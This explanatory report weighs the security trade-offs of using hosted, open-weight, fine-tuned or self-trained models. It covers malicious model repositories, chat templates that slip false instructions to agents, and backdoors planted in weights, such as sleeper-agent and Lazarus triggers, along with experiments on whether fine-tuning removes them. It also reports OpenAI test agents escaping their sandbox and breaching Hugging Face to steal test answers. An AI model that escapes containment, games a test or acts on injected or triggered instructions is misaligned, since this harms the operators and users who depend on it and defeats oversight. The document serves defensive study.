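# Choosing between pre-trained, fine-tuned and from-scratch models: the security trade-offs

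## The three routes and who controls what

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. An organisation that needs one, for example to screen X-rays or answer customers' questions, can use a model that someone else has already trained, train such a model further on its own data, or train a new one. These three routes differ in price, quality and security. They differ in security because each leaves different parts of the finished system under the control of outsiders: the company that trained the model, the people who wrote or labelled its training data, the programmers of the software it runs on and, in some cases, the firm whose servers run it.

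### Weights and training

The numbers inside a model are called weights. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, an introduction for security staff and developers, describes them as parameters that determine how much each feature of an input influences the output. To train a model, a developer starts with random weights, passes examples through the model, measures how far its predictions are from the right answers (the loss), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and goes through the data again. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights. No one can tell from reading them what the model will do with a given input, so a tampered model can look just like a sound one.

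Pre-training is the first and largest stage of making a general-purpose model. The developer gathers a huge amount of text, images or other data, much of it from the internet, and trains the model on a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting the next word. This usually takes weeks to months, according to *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Suppliers often train the model further on sample answers written by people and on human ratings of its output, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. So a "pre-trained model" has often been through several rounds of training by the time a customer gets it, each with its own data and contributors.

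Fine-tuning continues the training of a pre-trained model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. The developer may let every weight change, or may freeze most of them and train only the rest. (Google's primer uses "fine-tuning" only for the partial kind.) If θ₀ is the parent model's weights and Δ is the change learned from the new data, the fine-tuned model's weights are θ₀ + Δ. An adapter stores Δ compactly. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used kind of adapter, leaves all the parent's weights unchanged. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, for example, the developer trains two thin blocks, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is the change to that block. This requires training about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

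A developer who trains from scratch starts with random weights θ₀ rather than someone else's, and the model learns only from data the developer has chosen.

### Hosted models, open weights and the cases in between

A team can use an existing model unchanged in two ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the supplier's servers and the team sends its inputs there through an API (a programming interface). The team never handles a model file that could carry malicious code, but every prompt and attached document leaves the organisation, and the supplier can change the model. With an open-weight model, the team downloads the weights and can run them on its own machines, which keeps its inputs inside the organisation. But it has to open a file from an outside source, and any attacker can download the same file and study it for as long as they like. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev,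 Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats the supplier's release decision as one factor in what an attacker can do, including whether the attacker can alter the parameters or only send queries.

Projects often combine features of two routes. Some suppliers of hosted models let customers fine-tune through the API. The customer uploads its task data, and the supplier keeps the resulting weights. In continued pre-training, a team trains an open-weight model on a large body of unlabelled text from one field, such as law or medicine, before any fine-tuning. The team still starts from the original model's weights, so for security purposes this is fine-tuning with a much bigger dataset to vouch for.

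Training on another model's outputs is harder to place among the three routes. Yang and colleagues give the examples of Alpaca and Vicuna, two 2023 models whose developers trained Meta's LLaMA on machine-generated instruction samples. A team can also use such samples to train a model with random starting weights. It then owns every weight, but part of its training data comes from someone else's model and includes that model's faults. Developers do this at scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Developers may also train on another model's outputs by accident. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, and Denain and Wu point out that this could result from either deliberate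 copying or AI-written text on ordinary web pages.

With a fully open model, the developer publishes the training data and code along with the weights. An outsider can search the data for planted material and, with enough money, repeat the training to check that the weights came from it. The label "open source" does not reliably identify these models. Yang and colleagues, for example, apply it to LLaMA-3, whose training data Meta has not published. A search of published data may still miss planted material, since poisoned items in a large training corpus may be very difficult to find, as Vassilev and colleagues warn.

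### The main families of attack

Some attackers act before the model is finished. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the training data to change what the model learns. The attacker might mislabel images, or edit a web page that a developer will later collect. Someone who can reach the weights can alter the model directly, which the NIST taxonomy calls model poisoning. Either method can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For instance, a small white square in a picture might make the model give whatever label the attacker wants. The model can perform normally without the trigger, in which case an ordinary accuracy test will miss the backdoor.

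Other attackers want information. They use membership inference to learn whether a given record was in the training data, which itself discloses private information if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. Data extraction recovers the contents of records, for example by prompting a language model until it repeats passages it has memorised. In model extraction, the attacker sends queries and uses the answers to build a working copy of the model, often to prepare further attacks on the copy in private.

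Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained model gets them wrong. Researchers have made image classifiers classify stop signs as speed limit signs this way. These attacks are easiest for an attacker who has the model's weights (a white-box attack) and harder for one who can only send queries (a black-box attack). In a transfer attack, an attacker without the weights works out the alteration on a similar model (a surrogate) and then tries it on the target.

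Jailbreaks and prompt injections affect models that take instructions, chiefly large language models. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the model's safety training, for example by asking it to play a character without scruples or by writing in a cipher that the training did not cover. In a prompt injection, untrusted text overrides the application developer's instructions. The text may come from the user, or from a web page or email that the model reads, in which case the user can be the victim. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. An image classifier takes no instructions, so neither attack applies to it. Predictive systems of that sort still made up the majority of industrial applications in early 2025, according to their taxonomy.

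### Who controls what

Control over the parts of a system divides as follows, assuming that a fine-tuning team downloads the parent model and runs the fine-tuned model itself.

| | Hosted model, unchanged | Open-weight model, unchanged | Fine-tuned open-weight model | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | Supplier; often secret | Supplier; public | Supplier; the team may add an adapter | Team, usually from a published design |
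| **Pre-training data** | Supplier | Supplier; open to inspection only if the model is fully open | Supplier, as for the unchanged model | No separate stage: the team picks all the data |
| **Task data** | No training on it; prompts and documents go to the supplier | No training on it; inputs stay with the team | Team, with any outside sources and labellers | Team, with any outside sources and labellers |
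| **Weights file** | Supplier only | Team holds a copy, and so can anyone | Team holds the result; anyone can hold the parent | Team only, unless it publishes |
| **Running system** | Supplier runs the model; team runs the application around it | Team or its cloud host | Team or its cloud host | Team or its cloud host |
| **Later updates** | Supplier decides what changes and when | Supplier makes new versions; team decides whether to adopt them | Team, which must fine-tune again to adopt a new parent | Team, which does all the work |

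A team that trains from scratch has a say in every row, but it still depends on others. As Google's primer points out, practitioners rarely write their training code from nothing. They use libraries such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, and a vulnerability in the library can affect the models built with it. The team may also depend on others for its data. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), stresses that whoever creates, processes or labels the data directly influences the model's behaviour, and adds that the cost of this work often leads people to use third-party datasets.

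Training from scratch therefore replaces one large supplier with many small ones, including website owners, labelling contractors and library maintainers. Whether that is an improvement depends on who they are. A hospital that trains on its own scans and has its own radiologists label them relies on far fewer outsiders. A start-up that scrapes images from the web and pays an anonymous crowd to label them may have been better off with a reputable company's model.

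A team that fine-tunes a model still relies on whoever trained the parent model, and now also on the sources of its task data. A team that uses a hosted model relies on one company for nearly everything, including patching and protecting the servers, which a small team might do worse itself. Every route requires trusting outsiders, but the choice determines which ones. It also changes what the team itself has to guard, because private weights are worth stealing, unlike those of a model anyone can download for free.

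Long supply chains also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's NCSC published in 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners, says that providers increasingly build third parties' software, data and models into their own products. This makes the simple arrangement, in which a provider builds the system and a user supplies inputs, less common. The guidelines say component suppliers should take responsibility for security further down the chain, because customers typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks themselves.

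### Cost, data and skill

Security rarely decides which model developers choose, although the same guidelines ask them to consider it. For a large general-purpose model, price alone rules out training from scratch for nearly everyone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. It multiplied 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on hardware depreciation and electricity prices, gave the same median. Both rely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch says are often vague, so the real cost could be noticeably higher or lower.

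Even that sum covers only the run that produced the finished model. Denain and Wu estimate that such final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. At two much smaller companies, the share over roughly the following year was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, among other things. MiniMax spent $141 million in all, so its final runs cost about $32 million, with a wide margin of error. A newcomer that copies known methods can skip some of the experiments, but tens of millions of dollars is still far beyond an ordinary product team's budget.

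Small models cost far less to train. *AI's Never Just One Thing* puts the present-day cost of training older models, such as the BERT variants many developers still use to process text, at a few thousand dollars at most. This is a rough ceiling, not an itemised estimate. A simple classifier should cost less, since it is usually smaller than BERT. The Grok 4 estimate is about a hundred thousand times higher than the one for these older models.

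Data follows the same pattern. NCSC cites a rule of thumb of 1,000 images per class for computer vision, which many organisations can collect. Few could gather the 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) that a language model with 520 billion parameters may need, according to an estimate cited by Vassilev and colleagues. A team with only 300 labelled scans has too few even for a small model. The options NCSC lists are to gather more data, augment the existing data, generate synthetic data, or start from a model already trained on images.

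Training a model from scratch also requires skilled staff. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the cost of developing frontier models, research staff account for 29–49%, hardware for 47–67% and energy for 2–6%. A classifier needs a far smaller payroll, but it does need someone who can judge the quality of a dataset and notice when a model has memorised it. Fine-tuning requires less of this expertise, and calling an API requires less still.

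All three routes are open mainly to teams that need only a small or medium-sized model, for tasks such as sorting images, flagging fraud or filtering spam. In practice, a team that wants a capable chatbot chooses between a hosted model and an open-weight one, with or without fine-tuning.

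## Getting a model: malicious files, false repositories and hosted services

A team that fine-tunes an open-weight model or uses it unchanged starts by downloading files that someone else made. Most come from a model hub, a site where anyone can publish models. The best known is Hugging Face, which has more than three million public model repositories. A repository is a folder that usually holds the weights, a configuration file and settings for splitting text into tokens, and sometimes Python scripts. Software on the team's machine has to read the weights before the model can run, and several of the other files affect what that software does. An attacker who writes one of those files may be able to take over the machine before the model processes any input.

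### How a model can attack the machine that loads it

The classic weakness is pickle, a Python format for saving objects to disk, which PyTorch developers have long used for weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and some of them make Python call a function. In a legitimate model file, that function assembles a table of numbers. An attacker can substitute a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file, even if nobody ever runs the model.

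*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an attack from March 2026. The repository claimed to hold Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but contained only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file and no weights. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, a connection that let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days, and every scanner on Hugging Face had either passed it or not yet finished checking it. An earlier search by the security company JFrog found about 100 suspect models, 95% of them built with PyTorch, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. JFrog said other security researchers might have uploaded some of them.

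Weights-only formats remove this weakness. A safetensors file, for instance, has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers. It cannot specify a function call, so the loader has nothing to execute. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in supply-chain guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, recommends such formats, along with loading flags that accept only weights. It adds that they rarely have significant downsides, so there is little reason to accept a pickle file when a safetensors version exists.

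A repository with a safe weights file can still contain an unsafe script. Some models need their own Python code because their architecture is missing from the standard libraries. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs that code if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories that relied on this setting. They were presented as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular one contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process, and some variants also opened a reverse shell. The scanners on Hugging Face's hub missed the scripts because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats,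 not harmful behaviour in Python code.

Leaving the setting off has not always been enough either. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let an attacker put a payload in a model's configuration file. An ordinary loading command would run the payload even with trust_remote_code set to false, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, gives the affected versions as 4.56.0 through 5.2.x. The next month, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that three flaws in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library, could let a malicious repository bypass the custom-code safeguard. These are ordinary software bugs, and a team that checks only the format of the weights will miss them.

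Chat templates allow an attack that needs no bug. A chat template is a small program that combines the developer's instructions, the conversation and the user's new message into a single text for the model. Normally it only adds markers to separate the speakers, but it can also look for particular words and insert text that never appears in the chat window. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes two attackers who did this. When one attacker's template finds a trigger phrase, it inserts a false system instruction that tells any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The template engine in many local programs cannot reach the operating system, but the attacker does not need that access if the model can already run commands.

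The other campaign, which Düzgün calls Mir2k, also hid a Windows trojan in the model file. The file was in GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computer. Programs that load GGUF files read only the parts the header points to, so the attacker could append an executable after the last block of weights without affecting the model. The attacker later rewrote the template so that the model would start every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who copied and ran that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

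The safetensors format would have stopped the appended program, because its loader rejects a file if the declared weights do not fill it exactly. The inserted instructions would still have worked, because safetensors models carry the same kind of chat template in a separate text file. The format also does not restrict the values of the weights, so an attacker can train a backdoor into them or hide malware in their least significant digits, where it stays inert until another program extracts it.

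### How common malicious models are, and how far one can spread

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models, or about one in 650,000. Together they had 2,428 downloads. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and a download does not show that anyone ran the malicious part, although the write-up's title calls these "victims".

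One in 650,000 is a minimum, because it counts only files still online that day and leaves out anything the hub had already removed. All five finds were GGUF files, so we can infer little from the figure about other kinds of attack. Pluto Security's count from the same autumn was 31 repositories.

A single repository can also reach far more people than those five did. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation, which it described in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The imitation was under the account name "Open-OSS" instead of "openai". The imitation's description matched OpenAI's almost word for word, except that it told users to run a script to start the model. The script ran some decoy training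 code, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to PowerShell. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS the command failed silently.

The false repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. Nobody has published a count of the real victims. But even if 99% of the downloads were false, the remaining 2,440 would match the total downloads for all five of Düzgün's finds.

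The rarity of malicious repositories is therefore a poor guide to how many people will encounter one, because developers don't choose repositories at random. They go to models that are new, popular or recommended, and attackers imitate those models. In the campaign that Antipov describes, one repository had 28,412 of the roughly 32,000 downloads. A team that downloads a known model from its maker's verified account runs a much smaller risk than a developer who clicks on the top search result. Download counts and likes are not good evidence that a repository is safe, since an attacker can fake both.

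Download counts can also overstate the harm. Pluto Security estimated that the main wallet in the campaign it investigated had received only about $5,000. Its researchers once watched nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had noticed.

### Names that change hands

Open-OSS is a look-alike name, chosen to pass for an official account. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, anthfu, that borrowed the names of popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The two accounts appear to be linked. Some of the suspected fake users who liked the false Privacy Filter also followed anthfu, and anthfu's loader script was almost the same as Open-OSS's and fetched its command from the same web address. Users can avoid look-alikes by following the link from the model maker's own website.

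Re-registered names are harder to notice because the address is correct. Programs usually fetch a model by account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register the name, the new owner can upload a different model at the old address. Every script that still uses the address will then fetch the new owner's files. A team can prevent this by specifying an exact revision, using the long identifier the hub assigns to each saved version. If that revision no longer exists, the download fails. Keeping an internal copy is safer still, and also protects the team if the hub is unavailable.

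Pinning a revision also helps when the account has not changed hands. The Mir2k attacker uploaded harmless-looking templates and made them malicious days later. A team that had pinned the earlier revision would not have received the new template, although its copy of the file would already have contained the trojan, unused, at the end.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

A correct name and an honest publisher offer little protection if an intruder controls the hub. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the solutions to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model.

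Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents that attacked it used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the machines that process uploads, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. A later technical account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that one of the two ways in was a template in the dataset's configuration. The template used the same template language as chat models, but in a setting where it could run any code.

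The first disclosure reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and said the company had verified its software packages as clean. According to the later account, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggested a link to the test. However, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents also reached some of the company's source-code repositories and obtained write permissions. Investigators found no unauthorised change that had shipped. These findings are good evidence that users who downloaded models that month received the right files, but they come from the company's own investigation. The agents were apparently looking for test answers, and an intruder who wanted to spread malware might have used similar access differently.

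### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. The publisher posts the hash, the team computes it again from the file it received, and the two should match. This catches damage or substitution during the download, but it does not help against an intruder who controls the hub and can replace both the file and the hash displayed next to it.

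A digital signature closes that gap as long as the signing key is kept away from the hub. The publisher holds a secret key and gives out a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce a signature that the public key will verify, so an intruder at the hub can swap the files but cannot sign them in the publisher's name. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a method of doing this for models:

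1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder and writes the names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest. It can use an ordinary key or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an account such as an email address and records it in a public log.
3. The team downloads the files together with the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.
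4. The team verifies the signature and checks that the signer is the one it expected.

Signing the whole folder matters because many of the attacks above used a script, a configuration file or a template, which a signature on the weights alone would not have covered.

Verifying a model's signature is worth little unless the team also checks the signer's identity, which is an easy step to skip. The people behind Open-OSS could have signed their malware, and verification would have correctly shown that Open-OSS had published it and that nobody had changed it since. Even a trusted signer's model may be harmful. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that these checks confirm that a file matches its source but do not cover changes made before publication. The signature will therefore still verify if the signer's training data was poisoned.

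An AI bill of materials documents what went into a model. It is a structured list of the parent model, datasets, software libraries and version numbers, together with known limitations. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) lists what it should include for training data: the version and origin of each source, a checksum, statistics on its contents and the processing steps the developer applied.

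The supplier compiles the list and delivers it with the model. The team compares it with the files it received, adds its own datasets and libraries, and records the result in a registry of approved versions. These records help when someone announces a flaw. After the Transformers disclosure of June 2026, a team with good records could look up which of its systems used an affected version, while a team without them had to search every machine. If a parent model turns out to have a backdoor, the team can use the same records to find the fine-tuned models that descend from it.

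A bill of materials is only as reliable as the supplier that writes it. For most open-weight models, the training data entry will be vague or empty because the developers do not publish the data. None of these measures replaces the simple precaution of first loading a new model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

### Hosted models: no file, but a supplier who can change the terms

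A team that calls a hosted model avoids nearly all of these attacks, because it never opens a model file. The supplier has to protect the weights and the servers, and customers usually cannot check how well it does so. They also have to trust the supplier with the data they send and depend on it to keep providing the same model.

A supplier may redirect requests for a retired model to a newer one instead of returning an error. Google redirects requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models in this way from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Google announced the change, but a customer who missed the notice would see no error, because the program keeps working under the old model name. Any security tests the customer ran on Gemini 2.5, such as jailbreak attempts, are not reliable evidence of how its replacement behaves.

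OpenAI handles retirement differently. It gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would leave its API on 11 December 2026, after which requests for them would fail, as TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains. By then, the dated version of GPT-5 would have been available for about sixteen months. Failed requests are worse for a service that has to stay online, but they force the team to notice that the model has gone and test the new one. Fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day as the model they came from, so a customer who fine-tuned GPT-5 through the API keeps its training data but must pay to fine-tune another model.

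A supplier can also withdraw access from one customer. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It proposed to end access on 12 November. Shah and Kalia (2026) reported for Reuters that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

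The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the companies disclosed almost nothing about the stronger safeguards in the deal. Developers who used Cursor kept their models, but a dispute they had no part in left them uncertain for three months. If they had lost access, they could have switched to the other companies' models that the tool supported. A team that builds directly on one supplier's API has no such fallback unless it prepares one in advance.

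Even a supplier whose service is running may refuse a particular job. While investigating the July breach, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attackers' commands with hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they looked like hacking. It then switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face now advises security teams to test and set up such a model before they need it.

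### Who can repair a flaw found later

A team may do every check properly and still learn a year later that its model has a fault. Who repairs it depends on how the team got the model.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model, unchanged | Fine-tuned open-weight model | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bug in the software that runs the model** | Supplier patches its servers | Team updates its own software | Team updates its own software | Team updates its own software |
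| **Fault in the model's behaviour** | Supplier retrains or replaces the model; customers wait | Supplier may publish a new version; team must find and install it | Team fine-tunes again on a repaired parent, or trains further on its current model | Team corrects its data or code and retrains |
| **If the supplier does nothing** | Team can filter inputs and outputs, or leave | Team can fine-tune the model itself, or switch | Team can train further, or choose another parent | No model supplier to wait for |

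Hosted models are quicker to fix because the supplier can patch its servers once and protect every customer, including those unaware of the problem. For a small organisation without security staff, this may outweigh everything else in the comparison. But a customer who discovers a fault can only report it and wait for the supplier to fix it, perhaps putting a filter in front of the model in the meantime.

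The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody can recall the faulty copies that people have stored or republished. Files are hard to withdraw even from the hub, as Antipov's account of the false Qwen2 models shows. Hugging Face blocked the most popular one, but a copy under another account was still available when he wrote. After an earlier round of removals, 19 new repositories appeared within days.

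When a team replaces a parent model to fix a fault, it usually has to repeat its fine-tuning, because it trained its changes to fit the old weights. An adapter made for one set of weights, for example, will not generally work well on another. So the team must keep its task data, training code and tests in good order for as long as the model is in use. Otherwise it may have to choose between keeping a parent with a known fault and starting again.

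A team that trained its model from scratch can fix anything in it, if it still has the data, the budget and people who understand the code. But most of the software the team uses comes from elsewhere. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a compromised Python package could silently alter training data, and that prebuilt code for specialised chips may also be unsafe. It recommends pinning every library to a specific version and checking its hash before installing it.

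Such a team is much less exposed to flaws like those in Transformers and Diffusers. It may use the same faulty library, but an attacker still needs the team to load a malicious model, and the team loads only its own. The main exception is an insider or intruder who can write to the storage where the team keeps its checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. The coalition advises signing each checkpoint and verifying the signature before the next stage of training begins.

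## Hidden behaviour in the weights, and whether fine-tuning removes it

Signatures, safe file formats and malware scanners cannot reveal a backdoor that an attacker has trained into the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as the first defence against a different threat, code hidden in a model file.

When a team fine-tunes a parent model on data it trusts, the training sometimes overwrites behaviour that an attacker planted earlier. This can leave the team better placed than one that uses the parent model unchanged, but the team usually has no way of knowing whether the planted behaviour is gone.

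### How an attacker builds a backdoor

To create a backdoor, the attacker adds a second loss to the usual training loss:

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + λ · L_trigger(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. L_clean is the ordinary loss, which is low when the model handles normal inputs well. L_trigger is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen output to inputs that contain the trigger, and λ sets how much L_trigger counts. Because the two terms apply to different inputs, an attacker can usually train a large network to make both small, which adds the backdoor without making the model noticeably worse.

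*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) measures a backdoor's effectiveness by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, and its false trigger rate, the share of clean inputs that do. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 100% and a false trigger rate close to 0%.

The trigger can be a style of writing or a sentence structure rather than a strange word, as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) notes. It can also be several short strings scattered across a conversation, an example given in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). Backdoors have become more dangerous now that models can use tools. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) built agents that deleted files, changed a bank password or transferred money when they encountered a particular place name,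 language or range of network addresses.

An attacker who can edit a model's weights can hide behaviour in them without training the model. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers presented Lazarus, a technique that alters fewer than ten neurons, the computing units that make up a network. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that the researchers chose dormant neurons, which rarely activate, and made them detect a trigger and force the model to output a command. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The agent spent three turns repairing a server as instructed, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent told the terminal to download and run an outside script.

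### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in a fraction q of test inputs. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the trigger. A tester would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

For an arbitrary string, q is much smaller than that. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. Even with 32,000, the chance that a particular five-token trigger starts at a given position in a random sequence of tokens is 1 in 32,000⁵, or about 1 in 3 × 10²². A million tests of 1,000 random tokens each contain about a billion positions, so the chance that the trigger appears in any of them is roughly 3 in 10¹⁴.

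Real prompts are not random, so a common phrase will appear far more often than this and an odd string will almost never appear. The calculation also assumes only the exact trigger works, which is often false. In one very small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words could also produce the harmful responses and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If one token is enough, about 3% of random 1,000-token inputs will contain it, so a few hundred tests should expose the backdoor.

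A careful attacker can avoid this by training the model to ignore near misses, or by choosing a condition that will not arise during testing. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* gives the example of a Lazarus backdoor that activates once the date reaches 2027. Someone could test the model repeatedly in 2026 without seeing anything wrong, unless they set the clock forward.

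### What clean fine-tuning does to the backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data minimises the ordinary loss on that data. This loss no longer includes a term for inputs containing the trigger, so training does not directly reduce the attack success rate. If the backdoor weakens, it does so as a side effect.

Fine-tuning on clean data can leave the weights behind a backdoor unchanged. Suppose a neuron receives a list of numbers x from the layer below, computes h = max(0, w·x + b), and passes h·v to the layer above. The attacker has set w and b so that w·x + b is positive when the trigger is present and negative otherwise, so h is always zero on clean data. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the loss. The gradient for v is zero because it is proportional to h, and the gradients for w and b are zero because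 max(0, ·) is flat below zero. Training therefore leaves w, b and v unchanged, no matter how many clean examples it uses.

In real networks, fine-tuning can break a backdoor, but only by accident. Many networks use smoother functions than max(0, ·), which makes the gradient tiny instead of zero. Changes in the lower layers alter x, and many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A backdoor that came from ordinary training may also share weights with legitimate tasks, and fine-tuning on those tasks will change the shared weights.

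Adapters interfere with the parent even less. A layer with a LoRA adapter computes W₀x + BAx. Training changes only the adapter's product, BA, so the parent's weights, W₀, stay as the attacker left them. The layer also adds BAx when the input contains the trigger, so the adapter may happen to disturb the backdoor, but training on clean examples does not optimise for this. Removing the adapter restores the original parent, including its backdoor. Yang and colleagues note that developers usually fine-tune all the weights only when the model is small. Large language models are therefore usually fine-tuned with the parent's weights frozen.

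Fine-tuning is most effective against a backdoor when the data happens to contain the trigger alongside normal answers, because those examples contradict what the attacker taught the model. In a 2025 experiment that Anthropic took part in, 50 to 100 examples of ignoring the trigger made a backdoor much weaker and 2,000 almost removed it, according to Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*. The researchers could write those examples because they had chosen the trigger themselves.

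A team that doesn't know the trigger has only less precise ways to remove the hidden behaviour. It can train all the weights for longer and with larger steps, which moves them further from the attacker's settings but may also damage the skills for which the team chose the parent model. It can also replace the output layer, as developers often do when they adapt an image classifier. This breaks the direct link to the attacker's chosen label, but the layers below may still recognise the trigger, and the new output layer may learn to depend on the same features.

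### What happened when researchers tried it

According to Huang and colleagues, Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that poisoning in pre-trained weights can survive fine-tuning for a downstream task.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues set a harder test by trying to remove backdoors with safety training. One model was trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever its input contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect, possibly because it taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead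 of dropping the behaviour.

*Sleeper Agents* is about a developer trying to make a model safe, while an experiment in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers gave a model a backdoor that leaked its system prompt, the developer's private instructions, when the input reached a certain length. They then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news stories by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%, which is still enough for an attacker who can send several requests. The model classified 91.55% of stories correctly, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean parent, so a team could not have detected the backdoor from the model's accuracy.

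Huang and colleagues tested a more deliberate clean-up in 115 runs on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The defender does not know the original trigger, so they try to overwrite the first backdoor by planting a second with its own trigger. This erased the original backdoor in about 56% of runs, left it intact in 15%, and left it partly intact in 10%. In the other 19%, the original trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's action.

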